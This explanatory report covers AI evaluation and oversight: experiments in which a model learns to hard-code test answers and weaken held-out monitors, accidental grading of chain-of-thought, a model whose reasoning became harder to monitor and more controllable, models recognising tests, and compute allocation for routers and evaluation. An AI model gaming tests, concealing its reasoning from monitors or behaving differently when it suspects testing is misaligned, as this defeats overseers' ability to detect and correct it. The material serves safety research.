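In July 2026, researchers at Aether Research, an AI safety group, published preliminary experiments on training a model against a safety monitor. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on short programming tasks. A public test scored each answer, and the model could pass it by hard-coding the expected output. The researchers reduced the reward in proportion to one monitor's suspicion score and tracked how well the other monitors still worked.

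The experiment used six monitors. Four were language models that rated each answer from 0 to 10. The weaker Claude Haiku 3 and the stronger DeepSeek-chat were each used in two versions, one given only the answer and one also given the model's reasoning. The other two monitors were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. One was for detecting deception in general, and the other was for detecting hard-coding on this type of task. The probes were applied to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so any decline in their accuracy came from changes in the text, not from changes in how the trained model represents deception internally.

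The researchers measured each monitor's ability to separate hard-coded answers from honest ones with $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{hack}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{hack}}+\sigma^2_{\text{honest}}\right)}},\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is an average suspicion score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hard-coded answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The second equation holds if both sets of scores follow normal distributions. A useless monitor has a $d'$ of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

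A monitor can also fail without any fall in $d'$. If every score drops by the same amount, an alarm threshold set before training will miss more hard-coded answers, even though the monitor still separates them from other answers equally well. The researchers call this evasion rather than degradation. Resetting the threshold can fix it.

| Monitor used in training | Effect on the other monitors' $d'$ |
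|---|---|
| None | Most declined slightly as the model hard-coded more |
| Strong language model | Most improved, compared with training on no monitor |
| Weak language model | The probes declined |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors declined strongly, perhaps by more than the other probe |

The model rarely fooled the strong language-model monitor. When it did lower that monitor's score a little, the weak monitors' scores fell by at least as much. This could mean that a model able to fool the strong monitor would also fool the weak ones, but the evidence comes from very small reductions, often from 1.0 to 0.9.

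In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weak language-model monitor that could see its reasoning. For the strong version of that monitor, which they had held out of training, $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The strong monitor still gave high scores to hard-coded answers, but it began to give high scores to honest answers too, because the model's writing had changed in both. The weak monitors and the probes could no longer distinguish the two at all.

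AUROC understates this decline. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the company always sets the threshold to flag 5% of honest answers, the monitor would catch about 98% of hard-coded answers at a $d'$ of 3.75, but only 35% at 1.25. If a fifth of all answers were hard-coded, their share of passing answers would rise from 0.5% to about 15%.

These experiments show that spillover can happen, but not how much a developer should expect. They cover one starting model, one simple environment and a few dozen runs, and many of the error bars are wide. The researchers couldn't explain why some held-out monitors declined more than the monitor used in training. They also said they couldn't have predicted whether training on language-model monitors would help or harm the probes, or whether training on probes would help or harm the language-model monitors. They recommend having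 a specific reason, from theory or experiment, to believe that a held-out monitor will keep working after a particular training process. It isn't enough that the held-out monitor is of a different type, or that it and the training monitor made different mistakes before training.

### Protecting written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. It is the signal that developers have tried hardest to keep out of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. If a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, for example, its wrong answers look like honest mistakes, and only the reasoning may reveal the intention.

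Suppose a grader lowers the reward whenever a model's reasoning mentions editing the tests. The model can recover the reward by leaving the tests alone, or by editing them without mentioning it. In the second case, the misbehaviour continues but the reasoning no longer shows it. Developers who never grade the reasoning give the model no direct incentive to hide the edits this way.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they want to protect this signal. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) records that the company still did not train on the chain of thought. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

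Neither company has followed the practice consistently. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's own disclosures. A technical error exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller error, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic trained against Opus 4's chain of thought too, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

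Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have uncovered the larger error, for instance by inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the sample would almost certainly have included an affected one. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A more thorough test is to change only the reasoning in many recorded episodes and check whether the reward changes. Developers can automate this test and run it on every training environment before use.

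When Redwood Research published this criticism, it praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI then built a system that found the problem in its own earlier training runs. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's report. Graders had seen the reasoning of several models during part of their training, including in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, because access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability had stayed fairly constant.

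Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining doubt is about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a hidden goal in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only then, the penalty would apply in about 15 of every million training episodes. That is too few to show up in a comparison of average scores, but a very large training run might still contain enough of these episodes to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the run, so outsiders can't calculate whether it contained enough.

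### Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it monitorable. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decline in monitorability. To measure this, OpenAI gives a monitor the reasoning, the actions or both, and asks it questions about what the model did. The score combines the share of relevant cases that the monitor detects with the share of other cases that it correctly clears. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw both, but higher when it saw only the actions.

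Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, including more cases where Astra wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it remained in two sets of tasks, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which a patient offers an opinion. Astra's answers shifted in response to OpenAI's intervention, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of it.

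OpenAI also tests *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this may also be able to hide things from a monitor. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models.

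OpenAI says it is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the rise in controllability. The rise coincided with an improvement in what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. If that improvement contributed to the rise, part of the problem comes from capability, and a rule about rewards can't prevent that part. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires in unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning should still leave evidence.

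Researchers have identified several other indirect causes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewarding the wrong behaviour can make reasoning less informative. It also notes that grading a model's answers may change its reasoning, because the same network writes both. Redwood Research thinks this spillover, or training on the outputs of earlier models, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, depending strongly on the training data.

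OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says preserving monitorability is a core research goal, and that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. That is fair for the evasion results, but Astra's reasoning had also become less informative in ordinary tests. OpenAI released Astra because, in alignment tests, it violated restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company also says it will not accept further degradation beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it hasn't yet specified the limit.

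Commercial competition could make such a limit hard to keep. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) quotes safety experts who worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs parts of the network repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

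### When the model recognises the test

A behavioural test can also fail to show how a model would behave in real use if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This problem, called *evaluation awareness*, can affect even a new, secret test that was never used in training. If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw during training.

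Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

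The effect can be large even with moderate awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognises half of all tests and never misbehaves in the tests it recognises. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 5%. If the evaluators remove every run in which the model mentions being tested, and it mentions this in half of the tests it recognises, the measured rate will rise only to 6.7%.

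Models don't always say when they think they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations and its reasoning about being graded were significant and not always put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment of that earlier model underestimated awareness for a similar reason. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found 53% fewer serious alarms for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer after excluding tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness still could.

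Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated cybersecurity tasks, and that it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the results would be weaker evidence that it would attack real targets on the internet. AISI is still investigating this.

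Developers sometimes place a temptation in a task to see whether the model gives in, then train it on similar tasks to discourage it from doing so. Redwood Research warns that this training may teach the model to recognise artificial temptations, especially if the same process generates the training tasks and the tests. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions only after training had finished, so the model was not trained on them directly, though it could still recognise them from their general style.

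### The case for training on monitors

Some researchers think that developers should train on monitors anyway. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can produce good behaviour, and cites current language models as fairly well aligned in some important ways. Developers who refuse to train on a problem they know about may also release a worse model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that researchers can develop ways to prevent misalignment by iterating against a reliable detector, or even training on it, and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust.

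Suppose again that training against the monitor reduces its detection rate from 80% to 10%. By the formula above, the models that pass will be as safe as under selection alone only if training also cuts the misaligned share of all candidates from 20% to about 5.3%. If the share falls further, training is the better choice. The company would then be relying almost entirely on training, because the monitor would catch very few of the remaining misaligned models.

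Experiments suggest that the effect of training on a monitor depends on the monitor's accuracy and on the training method. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used a lie detector to label answers for training. One method, GRPO, has the model generate new answers during training and reinforces those that score well. With this method, deception rose sharply as the detector became less accurate, and the model deceived in the overwhelming majority of cases once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, which learns from a set of comparisons between answers, deception rose only somewhat and stayed far below that level. A company that wants to train on its monitor should therefore first measure the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, and should not assume that results from one training method carry over to another.

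Other researchers train models to make their reasoning more informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds an influence, such as a hint, to a prompt and checks whether the answer follows it and whether the model openly says so in its reasoning. The model gets 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is, and gets 0 if neither is. This penalises hiding an influence, but it also rewards the model more for following a hint and admitting it than for ignoring the hint. The frozen model that judges the reasoning is part of the training signal, so the company would need a different monitor to check the result.

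*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train for monitorability without using a monitor's verdicts. The model is trained to increase the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. When Anwar and colleagues deliberately damaged this connection in three models, the training recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in undamaged models. They propose it as an additional training stage, alongside the existing practice of protecting reasoning from direct pressure.

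The main difficulty with all of these methods is finding out whether they worked. When alarms become rarer during training, the model may be misbehaving less or the monitor may be missing more, and the developer can't determine which from the monitor alone. Researchers can investigate this with models in which they have planted a known fault. They would train against one detection method, measure how much less often the fault occurs, and then test how well the other methods detect it when it still occurs.

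*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, recommends deciding case by case which measures to train on and which to reserve. Training on more measures may reduce the number of failed models, but how well a developer can still measure alignment depends on the ones it reserves. It makes sense for the coding company to penalise obvious tampering, which it can confirm by checking whether the test files have changed. It should hold back monitors that assess intentions, because it has no comparable way to check their results.

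### How often to check

The company also has to decide when to run its held-out monitors. If it waits until training ends, it may discover a problem only after spending the whole budget. In the Aether experiments, monitors usually degraded gradually, so a few checks during training could have caught the decline earlier.

Every check gives engineers an opportunity to optimise against the monitor. If they save ten versions during training and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they are selecting partly for luck. With ten equally good versions and independent errors, the best result will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, on average. They optimise against the monitor more strongly if they return to an earlier version, change the data and continue training until the alarms stop. False alarms make this more tempting, because if a sound run has a 5% chance of failing each check,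 ten independent checks will interrupt about 40% of sound runs.

The company could choose a few checkpoints before training begins and let only the evaluation staff see the scores, telling the engineers only whether to continue or stop. To investigate an alarm, staff would read a sample of the model's work. If the engineers change the training in response, the monitor would count as partly used up. A second held-out monitor would run only once, on the final version, and would play no part in choosing that version. If it rejects the model, the company needs to record the rejection and find a fresh monitor for the next attempt, since the engineers will design that attempt with the failure in mind.

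## How dividing compute among routing, reasoning and experiments changes what is measured

Gate tests, sealed tests and held-out monitors draw on the same limited computing power as the rest of a developer's work. Some of that power goes to answering requests. A *router* selects the model, or the amount of reasoning, for each request. *Reasoning compute* is the computation a model uses while working on a task, either for a longer chain of thought or for repeated attempts. Computing power also goes to small experiments that test ideas before the developer commits to a large training run. If the coding company changes how it divides computing power among these uses, its scores can change even though the model stays the same. If a program learns to make that division, it learns from scores, which adds further optimisation pressure.

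### How developers divide their compute

In the most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. About $500 million of this, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The split is approximate, because Epoch combined press reports of total spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Final training runs also used less than half of research compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

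Later figures are less detailed. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for customers. According to Epoch, OpenAI was heading for about $9 billion in research compute spending in 2025 and had committed about $50 billion to all compute for 2026. Epoch's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These totals show how fast spending is growing but not how the companies divide it.

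Research now uses a lot of inference too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that what OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents is doubling roughly every month. Evaluation isn't listed separately in any of these figures, so outsiders can't tell whether testing has kept pace with experiments. If it hasn't, more candidates are now being compared on the same reserved tasks, which increases the false gain from picking the best.

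### How routers and adaptive reasoning work

Many routers start with an estimate of difficulty. A small program reads the request and predicts how likely each model is to succeed. A cascade instead tries the cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one only if the answer fails a check. In both cases the developer has to decide how much accuracy is worth, for instance by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{correct}]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{tokens}].$$

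If $\lambda$ is one percentage point per 1,000 tokens, using 4,000 extra tokens is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. A token budget is a cruder method that stops the model after a fixed number of tokens.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that update a model while it is in use from methods that only use more computation on each task. Learned routers combine learning with extra computation, because they learn when the extra computation is worthwhile.

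Bandit controllers learn from the results of their own choices, balancing options that have worked well against options they have rarely tried. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple one to decide whether a newly proposed program gets a full test. The controller estimates how often closely related programs improved on their predecessors, starting from 50% with wide uncertainty, and approves the test if the estimate plus one standard deviation is at least 50%. After one failure by a close relative, the sum is 57% and the new program is tested. After two failures and no successes, the sum is 44% and the program is rejected without a full test, so there is no result to show whether the rejection was a mistake.

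A model can also learn to choose its own reasoning level. In August 2026, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response with one of three words. "NoThink" means answering as quickly as possible, "Short" means reasoning briefly, and "Long" means reasoning at length. If the response is correct and continues for $L$ tokens after that word, the reward is

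$$r(L)=\begin{cases}1.3\times0.99984^{L} & \text{NoThink}\\ 1.2\times0.99994^{L} & \text{Short}\\ 1 & \text{Long.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer scores 0, and a response that doesn't choose a mode scores −0.5. For correct answers, NoThink scores highest up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that.

The reward alone wasn't enough to keep the modes distinct. In an earlier attempt on number puzzles, the model soon used the same word for every puzzle, and its responses were about equally long whichever word it chose. Extra reasoning rarely solved more of those puzzles, so the model had nothing to learn from the choice. For the main experiment, the researchers switched to competition mathematics, where difficulty varies widely. They also counted NoThink answers as wrong if they ran past 1,024 tokens and Short answers as wrong if they ran past 3,000. A correction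 favoured modes that the model used for less than a third of its responses. They phased out this correction by step 85 of 90, and the model was still using all three modes at the end.

The table compares the result with the untrained model and with models trained to use only one mode. MATH-500 contains problems like the ones used in training, GSM8K contains easier school problems, and AIME contains much harder competition problems. The AIME accuracies are averages over two years.

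| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.6%, 4,743 tokens | 83.1%, 1,930 tokens | 24.8%, 12,266 tokens |
| NoThink only | 66.8%, 1,096 tokens | 75.7%, 336 tokens | 12.1%, 3,768 tokens |
| Short only | 72.7%, 2,030 tokens | 75.6%, 440 tokens | 19.2%, 7,259 tokens |
| Long only | 80.2%, 4,507 tokens | 83.7%, 1,665 tokens | 26.4%, 11,881 tokens |
| Chooses its mode | 78.2%, 2,810 tokens | 78.1%, 459 tokens | 24.9%, 10,716 tokens |

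On MATH-500, the model that chose its mode used 41% fewer tokens than the untrained model and scored 1.4 points lower. Randomly mixing the Short-only and Long-only models to get the same average length would give about 75% accuracy, so choosing well added about 3 points.

On GSM8K, the trained model scored 5 points lower than the untrained one, which means about 30% more wrong answers. This is less favourable than Kassenaar and colleagues suggest when they describe it as staying within one or two points of the untrained model. They emphasise that it used 76% fewer tokens and beat the brief single-mode models. A developer who checked only problems like the training ones would have missed the 5-point loss. The evidence is limited to one small model, three training runs per method and mathematics.

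Adaptive reasoning can also make a dashboard that shows accuracy by mode misleading. Early in training, the Long mode was the most accurate. By the end it was the least accurate, because the model was using it for the hardest problems. An engineer who saw only the dashboard might conclude that long reasoning reduces accuracy and cut it. A fair comparison would require running every mode on the same problems.

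### A score belongs to a model and a budget

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, manages what it remembers and carries out its actions. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score may be a better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's features, but comparing it with a competitor's score on the standard harness would be unfair. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of compute alone, because the harnesses manage information differently.

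The number of attempts also affects the result. On the FrontierMath Erdős problems, Astra solved two under a fixed budget and a reported five across all attempts. A small chance of success on each attempt adds up over many attempts. Mathematicians who want the solutions may not care how many attempts each one took, but anyone comparing models needs to know the number and cost of all attempts, including failed ones.

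More compute can improve the score a lot and still raise the cost of each success. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials of personal-assistant tasks with two language models. A policy that gave the agents more resources when a task needed them raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. If an attempt originally cost one unit, the cost per success rose from about 1.7 units to 4.8. The extra resources would have lowered the cost per success only if the original success rate had been below 21%, since $1/4.8\approx0.21$. The higher success rate may still justify the cost when failures are expensive.

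To predict performance in use, the coding company should test with the same harness, tools, time limit, number of attempts and usual range of reasoning lengths that its customers will have. If the product returns one answer, the best of ten attempts is a poor guide to its performance, unless the product also generates ten answers and can pick the best. Testing at several compute budgets is better than testing at one, because the company will probably change its limits later. Tests for dangerous abilities need a much larger budget than ordinary use, since an attacker may be willing to pay for many attempts.

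### Testing a product whose model changes between requests

The score of a routed product also depends on the router and on what users ask for. It is

$$S=\sum_x w(x)\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,s(r,x),$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of requests of type $x$, $P(r\mid x)$ is the probability that the router picks route $r$ for them, and $s(r,x)$ is that route's success rate. Suppose that a small model solves 60% of repair tasks, a large one solves 80%, and the router sends half of the tasks to each at random. The product solves 70%. If the company then saves money by sending 70% of tasks to the small model, the product solves only 66%, although both models are exactly the same as before.

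The company therefore needs two kinds of test. In the first, evaluators send tasks through the product as a customer would and record the model, reasoning level and router version behind each answer. They should repeat this at different times of day if the router accounts for server load. In the second, they run the same tasks through every route. If the product's score falls but each route's score stays the same, the router is the likely cause.

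Benchmark tasks are often longer and harder than ordinary requests, so a router may give them more reasoning compute than customers usually get. Evaluators can check this by comparing the routes chosen for test tasks with those chosen for a sample of real requests of the same kind.

Average results are especially unsuitable for safety tests. Suppose the small model handles 5% of harmful requests and complies with 20% of those, while the large model complies with 1%. Overall, the product complies with about 2%. But an attacker who discovers which wording leads to the small model will succeed 20% of the time. Evaluators have to test each route directly, because a test of 200 harmful requests would send only about ten to the small model, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

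### When a controller looks better on old logs

Developers usually tune a router on records of past requests. The tuned router can score better on those records but perform worse later, because the mix of requests changes, sometimes in response to the router itself.

Suppose the coding company's product has a low setting that uses 1 unit of compute per request and a high setting that uses 5. The low setting solves 90% of ordinary requests but only 40% of security repairs, while the high setting solves 92% and 90%. The old router uses the high setting for all security repairs and, by mistake, for some ordinary requests that make up 9% of all requests. Engineers tune a new router to maximise accuracy in percentage points minus twice the average compute per request, and it learns to use the low setting for everything. In the logs, 1% of requests are security repairs. Later, customers use the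 product for more security work, and that share rises to 5%.

| Router and period | Accuracy | Average cost | Tuning score | Failed security repairs per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old router, past logs | 90.2% | 1.40 | 87.4 | 10 |
| New router, past logs | 89.5% | 1.00 | 87.5 | 60 |
| Old router, later use | 90.2% | 1.56 | 87.1 | 50 |
| New router, later use | 87.5% | 1.00 | 85.5 | 300 |

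The new router does slightly better on the logs but clearly worse in later use. The logs already contained six times as many failed security repairs, but security repairs were too rare to affect the score much. Attackers looking for weaknesses would have a reason to send more of the requests that the low-compute setting handles badly.

Retraining on newer logs may not correct the mistake. The new router never uses the high-compute setting, so its logs contain no evidence that this setting would have solved most of the failed repairs. The company could keep a random sample of real requests out of tuning, run each one at both settings, and report security results separately. It could also require the high-compute setting for security repairs, whatever the tuning score. This would use 4 extra units per repair, and the company would need to recognise which requests are security repairs.

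### EvoAlloc: learning which candidates to test

Experiments have the same problem when a learned system decides which results to collect. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues published EvoAlloc, a system that divides an evaluation budget among programs proposed by language models. For each new program, a language model decides whether to run a full evaluation, run a partial one where available, or discard the program. The model follows a written strategy and a list of lessons from earlier results.

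EvoAlloc revises the strategy as the search goes on:

1. After every ten new full evaluations, it writes a rival strategy.
2. It applies both strategies to the same new programs until they have disagreed on two whose full scores are known. It runs every evaluation that either strategy asks for.
3. It prefers the strategy that would have missed fewer new best programs. If they tie, it prefers the one that asked for fewer full evaluations, and then the one that asked for fewer partial evaluations.
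4. Outside these comparisons, it fully evaluates a randomly chosen 30% of the programs that the strategy rejected.

Dai and colleagues compared EvoAlloc with the ordinary method of fully evaluating every proposal, running each method five times on two tasks. In the first task, programs guided a fixed language model through 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. With 75 full evaluations, EvoAlloc's best program averaged 39.6%, compared with 35.3% for the ordinary method. In the second, programs placed 26 circles in a square to maximise the sum of their radii. With 150 full evaluations, EvoAlloc reached 2.547, compared with 2.343 for the ordinary method. EvoAlloc matched the ordinary method's final average after 28 full evaluations instead of 69 on AIME, and after 26 instead of 148 on the circles.

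These results are promising but uncertain. By a rough calculation from the variation between runs, EvoAlloc's final advantage is about 1.2 standard errors on AIME and 1.6 on the circles, so chance could explain either one. By the end of the full budget, EvoAlloc had also used 31% more language-model tokens than the ordinary method on AIME and 78% more on the circles, because it used what it saved to examine more proposals. The comparison also leaves out the compute used in the earlier runs that supplied its first strategy.

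The two scores also mean different things. For the circles, a program checks the exact quantity that the search is trying to maximise, so a higher score is a real improvement. On AIME, the search used the same 30 problems to choose programs and to report the final result, so some of the reported accuracy may come from luck and from tricks that suit those problems. EvoAlloc's partial evaluation selects on eight of these problems again. Running the final programs on new problems would show how much of the advantage carries over.

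EvoAlloc's rule for replacing strategies also favours those that test less. Across the ten runs, it adopted 21 rival strategies, all because they required fewer evaluations rather than because they missed fewer new best programs. Only 28 of the 428 rejected programs that EvoAlloc evaluated at random (6.5%) beat the best program found so far. If disagreements between strategies involved new bests at the same rate, about 13% of two-program comparisons would include one. In the rest, the strategy that tests less would usually win, whether or not it is better at recognising promising programs.

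The random evaluations partly counteract this. On AIME, they turned up six new bests, all after EvoAlloc had revised its strategy at least twice. Since they covered roughly 30% of the rejected programs, about 14 more new bests were probably missed over the five runs. When Dai and colleagues kept the random evaluations but withheld the results from the allocator, the average on AIME fell from 39.6% to 32.2%. This suggests that the allocator needs feedback on the programs it rejects, although five runs per version again leave a wide margin of error.

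### When a grader may reason

A model that grades answers can also use more or less reasoning compute. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 judges with and without explicit reasoning on picking the better of two answers. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the judgments worse, for instance by introducing irrelevant considerations.

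Their router, RACER, chooses the mode for each comparison. It maximises accuracy while keeping the average cost below a budget $C$, and it prepares for requests that differ from its training data:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\tilde\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[\text{correct}]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\max_{\tilde\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[\text{cost}]\le C.$$

Here $\pi$ is the routing rule and $\tilde\rho$ is any mix of requests within a chosen KL divergence of the training data. RACER approximates the worst mixes by giving more weight to training examples that it judged wrongly or that took a lot of compute to judge.

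The compute limit needs this protection because reasoning can use more compute on new data. If a plain judgment uses 1 unit, a reasoned one uses 3.4, and the budget averages 2 units per comparison, the router can use reasoning for about 42% of comparisons. If a reasoned judgment uses 4.7 units on new data, the same 42% raises the average to about 2.5 units, 27% over budget. Zhang and colleagues tested a shift between datasets with these ratios. A version of RACER that was cautious about compute use stayed within budget but judged less accurately than the version without this protection.

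On three standard tests of judges, with a budget of 4 units, RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the best of three existing routers. Some of this gain came from using more of the budget. With the largest judge, RACER reached 90.0% using an average of 3.9 units, while the best competitor reached 88.9% using 3.4. The comparison with the middle-sized judge is fairer because both routers used 3.4 units. RACER scored 85.8% there, and the best competitor scored 84.7%.

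Having a judge reason about only some answers saves money but can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two versions of the coding model are equally good, and the judge accepts 70% of each version's answers when it doesn't reason and 60% when it does, because reasoning uncovers more mistakes. If the router uses reasoning for 20% of the old version's answers and 50% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes longer explanations, the old version scores 68% and the new one 65%. If the score is also used for training, the model may learn to write answers that look simple enough for the router to skip reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that adaptive routing could apply stronger evaluation unevenly.

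### Decisions to keep outside the allocator

The coding company can safely let a learned allocator decide which candidates to try first on the development tasks and how much reasoning to use for most ordinary requests. Mistakes in these decisions are usually easy to reverse if other tests can reveal them.

People should set the budget and grading method for gate and sealed tests before seeing any candidate. If the judge reasons about one version's answer to a task, it should reason about the other version's answer too. Someone other than the allocator's developers should control total evaluation compute, since an allocator rewarded for saving money is also rewarded for cutting testing.

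The company should also fix the share of rejected candidates that receive a full evaluation. With 200 rejected candidates, a 10% sample means 20 extra evaluations. If one in 20 rejected candidates was an improvement, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one. A 30% sample raises that to about 97% but requires three times as many extra evaluations, so the company might start with a high rate and lower it only after reviewing the results.

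The company should treat replacing the allocator as a separate promotion. It should compare the old and new versions under the same total budget, using requests and candidates that neither has learned from, and check rare but serious categories separately. If the new version saves money but fails more security repairs, the company should reject it or lock that category to the expensive setting before trying again.

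## Setting aside compute for evaluation and verifying that it stays there

Even when people outside the allocator control the coding company's evaluation budget, evaluation competes with training and customers for the same machines, and it tends to lose. A successful training run raises a score within days, but nobody can point to the damage avoided when an evaluation prevents a mistake that might have surfaced months later.

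Setting aside compute for evaluation has an immediate cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, while demand exceeded its available compute. Anthropic therefore earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If additional customers had paid at the same rate, each dollar of compute moved from customers to evaluation would have cost Anthropic about that much in revenue.

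Evaluation also tends to take more compute as models improve. To find out whether a model can complete a long task, evaluators have to let it work through one, and each attempt uses tokens and occupies a sandbox throughout. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing a whole system or a group of agents instead of a model adds sources of variance. Evaluators then need more attempts to reach the same precision.

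Cuts to evaluation are easy to miss. If a manager reduces a test to a quarter of its size, the dashboard still shows a new score every week, and the score looks as precise as before.

### How much evaluation a decision needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a difference of two percentage points between a new version and the current one. Both versions attempt the same tasks. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which one passes and the other fails, and $\Delta$ the true difference in their pass rates. If the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (its *power*), it needs about

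$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

tasks. With disagreement on 10% of tasks, that is about 1,960. The number rises steeply as the difference gets smaller:

| Difference to detect | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 tasks | 7,800 tasks | 15,700 tasks |
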